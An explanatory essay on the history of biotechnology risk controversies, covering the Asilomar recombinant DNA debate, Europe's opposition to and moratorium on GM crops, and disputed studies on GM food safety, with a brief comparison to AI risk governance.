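At Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, two British specialists in gut bacteria, presented results suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other bacteria in the intestine. Anderson also pressed the working group on plasmids to admit how little experience its members had with microbes that cause epidemics.

More specialists joined the discussion at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that inserting DNA into K-12 would not make it capable of causing an epidemic. A microbe needs many traits at once to colonize the gut, cause illness and spread, and K-12 had lost several of them during decades in the laboratory. This was a good argument against a K-12 epidemic, but it was less conclusive about whether inserted genes might move into a hardier bacterium or harm an exposed laboratory worker.

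In 1979 an NIH team that included Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe published a direct test using polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can give them tumors. The team put polyoma DNA into a weakened strain of *E. coli*, then gave the live bacteria to mice by feeding or injection. The mice would have made antibodies against any virus that escaped and multiplied. The bacteria caused no infections.

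The team also injected the recombinant DNA without bacteria. A plasmid with one copy of the viral DNA did not infect mice unless the scientists first cut the viral part free. Polyoma DNA normally forms a closed ring, and joining it to a plasmid opens the ring. A mouse cell can recombine two copies of the polyoma DNA, joined end to end, into a complete ring. When a bacterial virus carried two such copies, the injections caused some infections, though far less efficiently than polyoma virus itself.

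Supporters of looser rules saw the results as strong evidence of safety, because putting a dangerous virus into bacteria had made it much less infectious. Critics replied that the double copies had given polyoma a new route into animals. Both readings fit the data. The experiments made Pollack's fear much less plausible, but they tested only one virus and a few ways of carrying it. Sheldon Krimsky, a science policy scholar who wrote a history of the dispute, judged that such tests left some core questions about new hazards unresolved.

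### Scientists and citizens who wanted stricter limits

Erwin Chargaff, a Columbia biochemist whose measurements helped reveal the structure of DNA, thought the NIH guidelines were far too weak. In a 1976 letter to *Science*, he argued that people can stop splitting atoms but "cannot recall a new form of life." He wanted to ban the use of bacteria that live in humans and eventually confine all recombinant DNA research to a single site. Liebe Cavalieri, a biochemist at the Sloan-Kettering Institute, warned in *The New York Times Magazine* that one unnoticed accident could spread a dangerous agent that nobody could eradicate.

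Their point about irreversibility was sound, but it matters only if the new organism can survive and spread. Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, had argued in 1974 that it could not. He reasoned that gut bacteria pick up foreign DNA all the time, so any advantageous combinations would already be common. But rabbits did not live in Australia until people took them there, and then they overran it. Davis's argument was a reason to expect low risk, but not proof, because it assumed that combinations similar enough to those in the laboratory had already occurred in nature.

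The dispute reached city government in the summer of 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes*, a set of teaching materials, lists Singer and Mark Ptashne among the defenders of the research, and the biologists Jonathan King, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard among its critics. The city council imposed a three-month ban, later extended to six months, and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

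Early in 1977 the board recommended allowing the research, with precautions somewhat stricter than NIH's, and the council wrote them into law. Citizens in Cambridge who spent months studying the evidence had reached a conclusion close to that of the scientists at Asilomar, although scientists had feared that public involvement would lead to a ban.

Critics also questioned the benefits. A text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) rejected the idea of using bacteria to make human insulin for people with diabetes. It recommended collecting more pig insulin and treating the few patients who were allergic to it, which it considered safer than having *E. coli* "churning out insulin in our guts." Human insulin from bacteria entered clinical trials in 1980 and went on sale in 1982. The feared accident never happened, and a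 ban would have blocked a drug that millions of people have since used.

### Fear of legislation and commercial prospects

NIH kept the Asilomar rules largely intact until the end of 1978, when it began to relax them substantially. By the early 1980s it had removed most controls on ordinary experiments. In 1981 Baltimore, who had helped lead the calls for caution, jointly proposed making the guidelines voluntary. In 1982 NIH's advisory committee kept them compulsory for scientists with federal funding but weakened them further.

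In *Molecular Politics*, a history of American and British policy from 1972 to 1982, Susan Wright attributes much of the relaxation of the rules to politics rather than to biologists learning that the risk was low. She argues that serious scientific uncertainty lasted throughout the period, so the evidence alone did not dictate any policy. In her account, leading researchers wanted to be free of outside control, while companies and governments wanted a competitive new industry. The Asilomar conference helped them by treating the dispute as a technical matter for biomedical researchers to settle.

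Wright's comparison of Britain and the United States supports her argument. Britain's advisory group included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, who did not stand to advance their careers through the experiments, and British policy differed from American policy between 1976 and 1978. British policy then moved back toward the American approach as worries about international competition grew.

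Krimsky made a similar complaint about who attended Asilomar. Most participants came from fields that stood to gain from the research, few came from the health sciences, and none represented environmental interests. He thought the organizers feared losing control of the issue. He also noted that they expected anyone who feared a hazard to show that it was plausible, rather than asking the experimenters to show that their work was safe.

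Scientists almost certainly wanted to prevent legislation. Singer wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", because she thought a law would be too inflexible. Boyer, who disliked the conference, said the attempt at self-regulation seemed self-serving to him. At Asilomar, fear of outside control made scientists more willing to restrict themselves, but after 1976, when Congress was considering bills, it gave them a reason to emphasize how safe the research was.

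The commercial interests are also easy to document. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer cofounded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Fredrickson's list of Asilomar attendees includes scientists from General Electric, the drug company Searle and research institutes run by Merck and Roche. Berg told Grace that the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in banning the research.

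Scientists also had a personal stake in their own experiments. Watson observed that participants at Asilomar thought their own work was safe but saw no reason to assume that their neighbors' work was. Pollack admitted that he was free to worry in 1971 because his career did not depend on the technique. If it had, he said, he would probably have found a reason not to worry.

These motives are a good reason to give little weight to the scientists' assurances in 1977, but they do not show that the assurances were false. Wright and Krimsky's criticism is most persuasive as a criticism of the procedure. People who feared regulation and wanted to get on with their experiments might well have missed or played down a real danger if it would have been hard to prove. Grace similarly could not tell whether the participants would have stopped a large part of their research if it had looked seriously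 risky.

### The safety record

The feared accidents did not occur. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments in twenty years without any documented hazard to public health. If the true accident rate were more than about three in a million, a million similar experiments would have less than a 5 percent chance of causing no accidents.

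That calculation assumes that someone would have noticed the harm, which is a safe assumption for an epidemic but less so for a cancer that appeared in a laboratory worker decades later. Krimsky pointed out that laboratories had no programs to check whether the organisms infected their staff. The record is also an average over mostly low-risk experiments, so it is weaker evidence about the most dangerous ones.

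Biologists also learned why most of the experiments were safe. They found that microbes in nature often exchange DNA, as Davis had argued. In 1977 they discovered that animal genes contain long interruptions, which animal cells remove before making a protein. Bacteria cannot remove them, so an animal gene taken straight from a chromosome usually does not work in *E. coli*. The Asilomar participants had been especially worried about random pieces of mammalian DNA. Without recombinant DNA, scientists would have struggled to show that most of this worry was misplaced.

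Judging by this record, the warning about accidents was a false alarm, but it is harder to judge whether it was reasonable in 1974. Berg told Grace that members of his committee thought there was probably little or no risk, but that nobody could say it was zero. He later said they had overestimated the risks, but that caution was still sensible because they had no data. Watson came to see the whole exercise as a mistake. Berg has the better argument, because the restrictions were limited and the scientists agreed in advance to revise them as evidence came in. The pause lasted about seven months, from the July letter to the end of the conference, although strict rules delayed some experiments by a couple of years.

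Berg was less certain during the dispute. In March 1977 the journalist Jim Lehrer asked him on television whether he regretted raising the alarm. According to Distillations, Berg said it had been right "in that time and place" but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again.

The conference may have neglected a more serious danger. Church told Grace that the participants should have considered deliberate misuse, which the organizers had excluded because they felt they could not control it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, reports emerged that its scientists had used recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg defends the narrow agenda on the grounds that such possibilities were still far off, while scientists were ready to do the experiments in question. That is a fair reason to leave weapons out of a short meeting, but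 not to treat Asilomar as a complete answer to the risks of gene splicing.

### Grace's comparison with AI

In 2015 Grace compared Asilomar with work on AI risk and found the predictions about equally complex. In both cases people had little useful feedback and reasoned about things that had never happened, often outside their own fields. She thought recombinant DNA was less novel than AI because dangerous microbes were already familiar and the remedies were mostly known.

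The biologists' clearest advantage was support from senior scientists. Three of the five organizers of Asilomar won Nobel Prizes, including Baltimore, who won his later that year. Concern about AI risk has had less support of this kind, though the gap was wider in 2015 than it is now.

The other large difference was timing. Grace found that the participants at Asilomar did almost nothing to prepare for the kind of distant danger that most work on AI risk addressed when she was writing. Baltimore told her that they had spent little time on anything more than about five years away. The case shows that scientists can act on a speculative risk from experiments they are about to do, but it provides no evidence that they will act on a risk they expect decades later.

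In 2017, AI researchers held a conference at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 recombinant DNA meeting, and produced the Asilomar AI Principles. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the 1975 meeting's lasting legacy is its model of scientists governing themselves. Berg doubted that the model would work well elsewhere. He credited the meeting's success to scientists raising the alarm themselves and agreeing on rules before a permanent opposition formed. By 2004 he thought a similar conference would fail to resolve the dispute over genetically modified crops, because economic interests and conflicts over values were already entrenched.

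## European opposition to genetically modified crops since 1990

When Berg concluded in 2004 that no conference could settle the dispute over GM crops, the European Union (EU) had just gone more than five years without approving any new ones. Scientists had made the first GM plant, an antibiotic-resistant tobacco, by 1982, but in the mid-1980s most Europeans did not know what the technology was. The few opponents, among them the German Greens and the Green Alliance in Britain, mostly held conferences and lobbied officials. In *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*, a study of how people take up new food technologies, Mohorčich (2018) describes much of this early activism as academic.

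European governments agreed on their first common rules in 1990. Under Directive 90/220, which took effect in October 1991, a company applied to one country's authorities for approval. If they favored the product and another government objected, representatives of all the member states voted on it. A government could also provisionally ban an approved product on its own territory if it had reason to think the product was dangerous.

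### The turn of 1996 to 1999

In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease (BSE). Officials had said for years that British beef was safe. On 3 April the EU authorized a GM soybean, according to the trade news site Just Food, and American shipments arrived that autumn. Exporters had mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained them.

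The BSE crisis was a trigger event, meaning an incident that quickly changes public opinion on a technology, whether or not it is logically connected to the risk. BSE has no connection with gene modification, but the crisis was some evidence about how far to trust official assurances on food, so Europeans who became warier of GM food afterwards had some reason to. Some Europeans did misunderstand the science. In a survey reported by Just Food, 35 percent of Europeans agreed that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do, and another 30 percent did not know.

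In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. In *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, Gaskell (2000) recalls that one British headline called her "The World's first", and that within a day the press was using phrases like "Hitler's dream." Within three days newspapers were writing about eugenics and designer babies.

Gaskell, a social psychologist, also thought that the amount of coverage itself turned people against GM food. Mohorčich reports that opposition rose more in Europe than in the United States, and that coverage had also grown more in Europe between 1993 and 1996, although European newspapers were not reliably more negative than American ones. This is weak evidence that coverage caused the opposition, since editors also print more about a subject when readers are already worried.

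Campaigners drew newspaper coverage with their protests. Some occupied Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes, some took off their clothes at the World Food Summit in Rome, and others pulled up crops in test fields. These groups were small, and they had much more effect on supermarkets than elsewhere, because supermarkets sell directly to the public and can drop an ingredient at little loss.

In March 1998 the small British supermarket chain Iceland, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food. Nearly every large European chain followed within about a year. Gaskell says they acted more to protect their competitive position than out of concern about safety. The chains were reacting to public anxiety, but shoppers took the reaction as proof that the anxiety was justified. People in Gaskell's British focus groups said,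 "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

### What the surveys measured

Evidence for the change in opinion usually comes from Eurobarometer, a series of surveys for the European Commission. Interviewers asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Most people with clear views fell into one of three groups: supporters who saw no risk, supporters who saw a risk but accepted it, and opponents, who answered that GM food was risky, useless, immoral and not to be encouraged. Gaskell called these three groups the "decided public". Opponents' share of this public rose from 39 percent in 1996 to 53 percent in 1999.

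Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues (2006), in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*, give the share of supporters in each country. Subtracting it from 100 gives the share of opponents:

| Opponents, as a percentage of the decided public | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51 | 81 | 76 | 88 |
| France | 46 | 65 | 70 | 71 |
| Austria | 69 | 70 | 53 | 75 |
| Britain | 33 | 53 | 37 | 52 |
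| Netherlands | 22 | 25 | 35 | 52 |
| Spain | 20 | 30 | 26 | 26 |

Britain's 1999 figure is 53 percent in the survey data, though some accounts give it as 51. Each country's sample had about 1,000 people, only half of whom had a decided opinion, so chance alone could produce a change of about six points. The early changes in Austria and the Netherlands are small enough to be due to chance, but those in Greece, France and Britain are far larger.

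These percentages exclude people who gave mixed answers or none, though people often quote them as if they described everyone. Among all respondents, the two kinds of supporter together fell from 32 to 21 percent, while opponents rose only from 20 to 24 percent.

The timing of the surveys also limits what they can show about causes. The 1996 survey took place in October and November, months after the BSE announcement, so it did not measure opinion before the crisis. The next took place in November 1999, according to *Biotechnology and the European public* (2000), after supermarkets had taken genetically modified food off their shelves and governments had stopped approvals. Those decisions may have caused part of the rise in opposition.

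Opposition to GM food also outlasted the late-1990s pessimism about biotechnology. Gaskell and colleagues found that by 2005 Europeans were about as optimistic about biotechnology in general as they had been in 1991, yet in the EU, which by then had 25 members, 58 percent of people with an opinion on GM food opposed it.

### How five governments stopped approvals

From 1997 several governments used the safeguard clause to ban GM crops that the EU had approved. Greens joined the governments of France in 1997 and Germany in 1998 and ran the environment ministry in each. Environment ministers from the member states voted on GM approvals in the EU Council, so a party with a small share of the national vote could have a large influence on the decisions.

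At the decisive meeting in Luxembourg in June 1999, ministers negotiated for 20 hours. The Independent reported that they rejected a French call for a formal moratorium after Britain objected that it would be illegal. But France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labeling GM products and tracing them through the food supply.

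Five of the fifteen countries could block an approval because it required a qualified majority, 62 of the 87 votes in the Council. France and Italy had ten votes each, Greece five, Denmark three and Luxembourg two. Together they had 30, which left at most 57 in favour.

Seven more governments, including Germany and Spain, signed a separate declaration promising to authorize no GM product "until it is demonstrated that there is no adverse effect" on health or the environment. Taken literally, this is the strong form of the precautionary principle. The text is in *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a document from Europaudvalget, the Danish parliament's committee on Europe. Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither declaration.

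Jürgen Trittin, Germany's Green environment minister, called the result "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that", as quoted in Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999). The five governments could not have maintained it alone, because the rules allowed the Commission to approve a product itself if ministers reached no decision. The Commission had already put applications on hold after a study suggested that GM maize might endanger a butterfly, The Independent reported.

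Biotechnology companies faced different bans in each country, and many came to prefer a single strict European rule. This pushed standards upward, because governments that wanted strict rules could block any proposal for looser ones.

### When the moratorium began and ended

Accounts date the moratorium from 1998 or 1999 and end it anywhere from 2002 to 2004, because they are dating different events.

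| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 1998 | The Commission approved MON810, an insect-resistant maize |
| October 1998 | Last authorization of any GM organism under the 1990 directive |
| June 1999 | Five governments declared that they would block new approvals |
| August 2003 | The World Trade Organization (WTO) set up a panel to judge the dispute |
| May 2004 | The Commission authorized Bt11 sweet corn |

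The EU's halt in approvals of genetically modified (GM) organisms is best dated from October 1998 to May 2004, and it became declared policy in June 1999. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) says that no GM crop had been approved since April 1998. A Commission memo, reprinted as Times Higher Education's *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU*, counts all GM organisms and says that none had been authorized since October 1998. It lists 18 authorizations in the seven years before that date and 13 applications still pending when a new directive replaced the old one.

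The 2004 approval allowed imports of canned sweet corn but did not allow farmers to grow the crop. New rules on labeling and tracing GM products had taken effect that April, which met the condition the five governments had set.

By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the WTO. The EU denied that any moratorium existed, but a WTO panel found in September 2006 that one had lasted from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the panel's review period ended. According to a summary by the WTO (2006), the moratorium broke trade rules because it caused "undue delays", both in general and for 24 of the 27 products at issue. The panel also ruled against the national bans because governments had not based them on proper risk assessments.

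The panel did not decide whether GM food is safe, though the ruling is sometimes cited as finding that it is. It rejected the complaining countries' other claims against the moratorium itself. The EU could have stayed within the rules while turning down some of the same applications, if it had examined them promptly and based its refusals on a risk assessment.

The ruling changed less than the winners had hoped. In 2005, while the case was under way, the Commission had asked the Council to lift five countries' bans on eight approved products. Ministers voted down all eight proposals, the first time a qualified majority had opposed the Commission on GM organisms (Times Higher Education, *GMOs*, 2005). According to the WTO (2010), the EU authorized 34 GM organisms between the start of the panel and December 2010, but overwhelmingly for import. When Mohorčich wrote in 2018, MON810 was still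 the only GM crop European farmers could legally grow, and Spanish farmers grew it on roughly 100,000 hectares.

### Why the United States went the other way

In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration announced it would regulate food from GM plants much like other food, judging the product rather than how it was made. The agency made consultation voluntary for companies and required no special label. By about 2000, GM varieties made up over half of the American soybean crop, a quarter of the corn and more than 70 percent of the cotton, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology.

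One explanation for the difference is that Europeans trusted their regulators less. Gaskell notes that many European governments promoted biotechnology as an industry while also regulating it, and that viewers wondered whether a scientist on television was independent or in business. This explanation is plausible after BSE. But trust in industry and its scientists improved substantially between 1999 and 2005, and support for GM food still fell in most countries after 2002. Distrust may have started the opposition without sustaining it.

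Another explanation is that GM food had no added benefit for shoppers. The first GM crops saved farmers money on controlling weeds and insects, but the food was no tastier or healthier. Europeans accepted the use of GM bacteria to make medicines, even when they thought it risky, because they considered it useful. This explains well why Europeans treated food and medicine differently, but it explains less easily why Europe and America differed, since American shoppers were eating the same crops. In interviews, Americans did rate GM food as more beneficial than Europeans did, but they may have done so because they had already accepted it.

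The cultural explanation fits the data worst, at least if it means that Europeans dislike new technology. Gaskell and colleagues found Europeans about as optimistic as Americans and Canadians about computers and biotechnology in general. Many Europeans did think GM food was unnatural, but so did most of its supporters. Among those who saw no risk in it, 57 percent agreed that it was "fundamentally unnatural." Some scientists replied that farmers had been altering plants for 10,000 years, but Gaskell doubted that this would persuade people who objected to moving genes between species.

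Institutions and timing explain more of the difference between Europe and North America on GM crops than public attitudes do. Canada is the most useful comparison, because Canadians' views of GM food were close to Europeans', yet Canada grew GM crops on a large scale and joined the WTO complaint against Europe. In North America, regulators had settled their rules and farmers had planted millions of acres before most people had heard of the technology. In Europe, GM imports arrived while governments were still arguing about the rules, and the voting system let a minority of those governments stop approvals for everyone, including the Dutch and the Spanish, who were mostly in favor in 1999.

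The contrast between the United States and Europe is also smaller than it looks, because on both continents GM crops did best where shoppers did not see them. American restaurant chains, worried about campaigns over french fries, told farmers that they did not want GM potatoes, and the crop disappeared. American farmers did not grow GM wheat commercially in those years either. Europe, meanwhile, kept buying GM grain for animals. The European Commission's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004) notes that Bt11 maize was already widely used in Europe in feed, oil and sugar.

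### Costs, gains and Golden Rice

European research on GM crops shrank. In a statement in Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003), the European Commission blamed public doubts and uncertainty about law and markets for a "sharp decrease in biotech research." The Commission had reason to stress the loss because it wanted a biotechnology industry, but companies did have reason to leave a market where nobody could say when approvals would resume. Outside Europe, poor countries that exported food feared losing European customers if they planted GM crops.

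In return, Europeans got labels and a system for tracing GM ingredients, which let people avoid these foods for any reason. That is a gain even if GM food is harmless. Nobody has shown that the moratorium prevented any illness.

The most serious charge against the opponents concerns Golden Rice, a GM rice whose yellow grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, working in Switzerland and Germany, reported creating it in 2000. Lack of vitamin A blinds an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, about half of whom die within a year of losing their sight. Greenpeace campaigned against the rice, arguing that people would have to eat impossible amounts of it and that varied diets and vitamin supplements were better remedies. The first objection was fair at the time but became much weaker in 2005, when scientists produced a version with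 up to 23 times as much beta-carotene.

The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice. Their calculation assumes the rice was available from 2000, but the improved version did not exist until 2005. The International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding that version into local varieties, reported in 2014 that it yielded less than ordinary rice in Philippine trials. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that such breeding problems, rather than activists, had kept the rice from farmers.

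Activists added to the delay. Protesters destroyed a Philippine test plot in 2013, and the wider dispute led governments to demand more evidence for Golden Rice than for ordinary rice. In 2021 the Philippines allowed farmers to grow Golden Rice, but in April 2024 a court there revoked the permit after Greenpeace and others sued. By then breeding problems were no longer the main obstacle. The opponents bear some responsibility for the harm, and their share probably grew over time, but the figure of 1.4 million is not a reliable measure of what they caused.

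### The European law on new genomic techniques

Since 2012 scientists have been able to edit a plant's DNA at a chosen point with CRISPR, often without adding genes from another species. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in July 2018 that plants made this way still fell under the GM rules. The Commission proposed separate rules in July 2023, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted them on 17 June 2026.

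The new law, Regulation 2026/1388, covers edits to a plant's own genes and the insertion of genes from plants it could breed with. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes two categories of these plants. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and the law treats them like conventional plants once officials have verified this. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and still need a risk assessment and authorization under the GM rules.

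At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, however small the edit. Most GM crops of the 1990s had these traits. The reform does not change the rules for those crops, because plants with a gene from an unrelated species remain under the old law.

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, gene-edited plants remain subject to the GM rules. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that in September Slovakia asked the Court of Justice to review the law and a group of German organic plant breeders brought a separate case.

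ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from the Austrian GM-free food industry, welcomes Slovakia's challenge and objects that shoppers will lose labeling and traceability for most of the new plants. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's members have a commercial stake because they sell food as GM-free, but their complaint is about what Gaskell identified in 1999 as Europeans' crucial concern, that without labels they had no choice.

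## Evidence on the safety of GM food and the influence of industry money since 1998

Most of the public argument over whether GM food is safe to eat has been about a few animal studies. The first became news in August 1998, as British supermarkets were starting to drop GM ingredients. Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and damaged their immune systems. He warned that people who ate GM food were "unwitting guinea pigs in a mass experiment", according to Farmers Weekly's *Review of work of GM scientist* (1999).

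The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein toxic to some insects. Pusztai's team fed rats either these potatoes, ordinary potatoes, or ordinary potatoes with the lectin mixed in. If only the GM potatoes caused an effect, the lectin could not be responsible, which seemed to leave the genetic engineering itself as the cause.

That reasoning works only if the potatoes were otherwise alike, but the GM potatoes had almost 20 percent less protein than the ordinary ones, according to the Royal Society's *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999). In the longer trial, which lasted 110 days, the scientists therefore gave the rats eating GM potatoes extra protein, and an inadequate supplement could have produced the effects. As far as the reviewers could tell, the people taking the measurements also knew what each rat had eaten. The team made many comparisons among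 few animals, which makes spurious results more likely. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 14 independent comparisons will more likely than not produce at least one "significant" difference where none exists.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had sent the data to six anonymous reviewers. It said that nobody should draw conclusions from the work. It added that even a sound result would have applied only to one gene in one crop, eaten by one species. No company ever sold these potatoes.

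### How scientists treated Pusztai

These criticisms of Pusztai's method are convincing, but his employer went well beyond them. Flynn and Gillard (1999) reported in The Guardian that the Rowett Institute had authorized the interview, then seized his data, forced him to retire and banned him from speaking out. The institute said he had become "muddled" over experiments that had not taken place. If that was true, it had good reason to correct him in public, but not to stop him from answering. Pusztai was not fully open either, since he told the Royal Society that more data existed but did not provide it.

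In October 1999 The Lancet, a leading medical journal, published some of the results in *Effect of diets containing genetically modified potatoes expressing Galanthus nivalis lectin* (Ewen and Pusztai, 1999). Ewen and Pusztai had examined six rats on each diet after ten days. They attributed growth in the stomach lining mainly to the lectin, but suggested that the genetic engineering might have contributed to changes in the intestine. According to edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research*, Harry Kuiper and two other Dutch scientists replied in the same issue that the experiments had too few animals and lacked controls.

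The Lancet's editor explained his decision to publish the paper in an editorial, *Genetically modified foods* (Horton, 1999). The paper had gone through six reviewers and three revisions, and he said that publishing it was not a "vindication" of Pusztai. One reviewer thought the data were flawed but still wanted them in print, because otherwise people would claim a conspiracy to suppress them. *Publish and be damned* (Collins, 1999) gave the Royal Society's answer that many readers would trust the conclusions simply because a serious journal had printed them. Horton had the better case for releasing the data, since the claim had been public for more than a year and other scientists could not check it. Collins was right that the paper's speculation about genetic engineering went further than six rats per diet could support.

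Two days before publication, Horton received an angry telephone call. He told Flynn and Gillard that the caller had said publishing the paper would have implications for his position as editor. They identified the caller as Peter Lachmann, president of the Academy of Medical Sciences, who confirmed the call but categorically denied making a threat. Lachmann was also a director of a biotechnology company and an adviser to a drug company that invested heavily in the field. These interests are relevant, but reviewers with no such ties shared his opinion that the science was bad.

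### Monarch butterflies

Other scientists handled the next dispute, over Bt corn and monarch butterflies, much better. Bt corn makes a protein from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that kills certain moth caterpillars. In *Transgenic pollen harms monarch larvae*, Losey, Rayor and Carter (1999) dusted its pollen onto milkweed leaves, the only food of monarch caterpillars. After four days, 44 percent of the caterpillars on those leaves had died, while all those on leaves with ordinary pollen or none survived, according to the Institute for Social Ecology's *Butterfly Experiment Highlights Biotech Hazards* (2000). The study led the European Commission to put GM applications on hold.

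The result should not have surprised anyone, because the protein was meant to kill caterpillars, and butterflies and moths belong to the same order of insects. The risk to monarchs depended on how much pollen they eat in the wild. Parrott Lab's *GMO corn kills monarch butterflies*, a web page by a plant science group at the University of Georgia, makes the fair criticism that John Losey's team never measured the dose or compared it with field conditions. The page also calls the paper "junk science", which is unfair to a short laboratory report on a good question.

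*Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* recounts how American regulators and the industry jointly supported research on whether pollen from Bt corn threatened monarch butterflies. Mark Sears and other entomologists published the results in 2001 in several papers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Milkweed inside cornfields carried an average of about 170 pollen grains per square centimeter, and pollen from the two most common types of Bt corn had no acute effect on caterpillars even at 1,000 grains. An older type, event 176, did harm caterpillars at realistic doses, but farmers grew it on less than 2 percent of corn land and companies were withdrawing it. Sears and his colleagues judged the effect on the monarch population negligible.

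Losey was thus right that the pollen could kill monarchs, but the fear that it would wipe them out was a false alarm. Prospect's *The butterfly flap* reports that a colleague's criticism put him in a difficult position, because he was an assistant professor who needed senior scientists' support for tenure. He published anyway. European regulators still recommend a 20-meter gap between Bt maize and protected habitats because of this hazard, although the *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report* by EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, calls the risk to other butterflies and moths "largely hypothetical".

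### Séralini's rats

In September 2012 the journal *Food and Chemical Toxicology* published a two-year rat study led by Gilles-Éric Séralini, a biologist at the University of Caen in France. His team fed rats NK603, a Monsanto maize that tolerates the company's herbicide Roundup, or gave them Roundup in their water. The study included photographs of rats with large tumors and reported that females in the treated groups died two to three times as often as the controls.

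Séralini divided the 200 rats into 20 groups of ten, with only one control group for each sex. International guidelines for cancer studies call for at least 50 animals of each sex per group. He also used a strain of rat that often develops tumors in old age without any treatment. Two of the ten control females died before the end of their group's average lifespan, compared with seven of ten in the treated group with the most early deaths. If the diets made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time, and this was the most extreme of nine such comparisons. Higher doses did not consistently do more harm.

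The journal's editor, A. Wallace Hayes, retracted Séralini's paper in November 2013. He found no fraud and cited inconclusive results, an odd reason for retraction because journals publish many inconclusive studies. Séralini republished the paper in 2014 in *Environmental Sciences Europe*, whose editors did not repeat the scientific review, so republication added nothing to the evidence.

People on both sides had financial ties, some of them undisclosed. In 2017 The New York Times reported on documents showing that Hayes had agreed to consult for Monsanto; he said he was not under contract when he retracted the paper. Séralini had declared no competing interest, but *Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects* reports that his funds came from CRIIGEN, a French research group financed by a foundation that has supported campaigns against GM crops. The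 review's first author, Miguel Sánchez, worked for ChileBio, which GM crop companies fund.

The EU paid for a better test, called G-TwYST. Its scientists fed NK603 maize to groups of 50 rats of each sex for two years and in 2019 reported finding no adverse effects. This result is far stronger evidence about the maize than either side's finances are.

### What the National Academies found

The broadest assessment, the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), found no evidence that GM foods on the market were riskier to human health than their conventional counterparts. Its committee of 20 people from different disciplines heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 public comments.

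Many of the animal studies were too small to detect modest effects, so the committee also looked at two much larger bodies of data. Records of livestock health from before and after farmers switched to GM feed showed no harm. The committee also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where they ate little. Cancer trends, for example, were similar in both regions. Celiac disease and autism also rose similarly in the United States and Britain.

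Such comparisons would reveal a large effect but could miss a small one, because diets and diagnoses differ between countries for many other reasons. The committee acknowledged this limit and warned against treating all GM crops alike. Nearly all its data came from crops that resist insects or tolerate herbicides, so a plant with a different new trait would need its own assessment.

The findings on the environment were more mixed. Farmers sprayed less insecticide on Bt maize and cotton, and fields of Bt crops tended to have more kinds of insects than sprayed fields of ordinary crops. But pests evolved resistance where farmers grew Bt crops without enough ordinary plants nearby to sustain susceptible insects. In India, the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, became widely resistant to two Bt toxins.

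Weeds also evolved resistance. Most herbicide-tolerant GM crops survive glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, and repeated spraying favored the few weeds that survived it too. By 2016 resistant weeds were a major agricultural problem in many places. This was a harm, though it came from relying on one herbicide and was far from the planetary disaster that some opponents feared. The committee also could not determine whether glyphosate had reduced monarch numbers by killing milkweed, which is a separate concern from toxic pollen.

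The National Academies funded their report with money from foundations, the US Department of Agriculture and their own funds, not from seed companies. But in 2017 Sheldon Krimsky, the historian of the recombinant DNA dispute, and Tim Schwab of the campaign group Food & Water Watch reported that six of the 20 committee members had financial conflicts of interest not disclosed in the report. The academies should have disclosed them, but the trends in cancer and livestock health come from public records that anyone can check.

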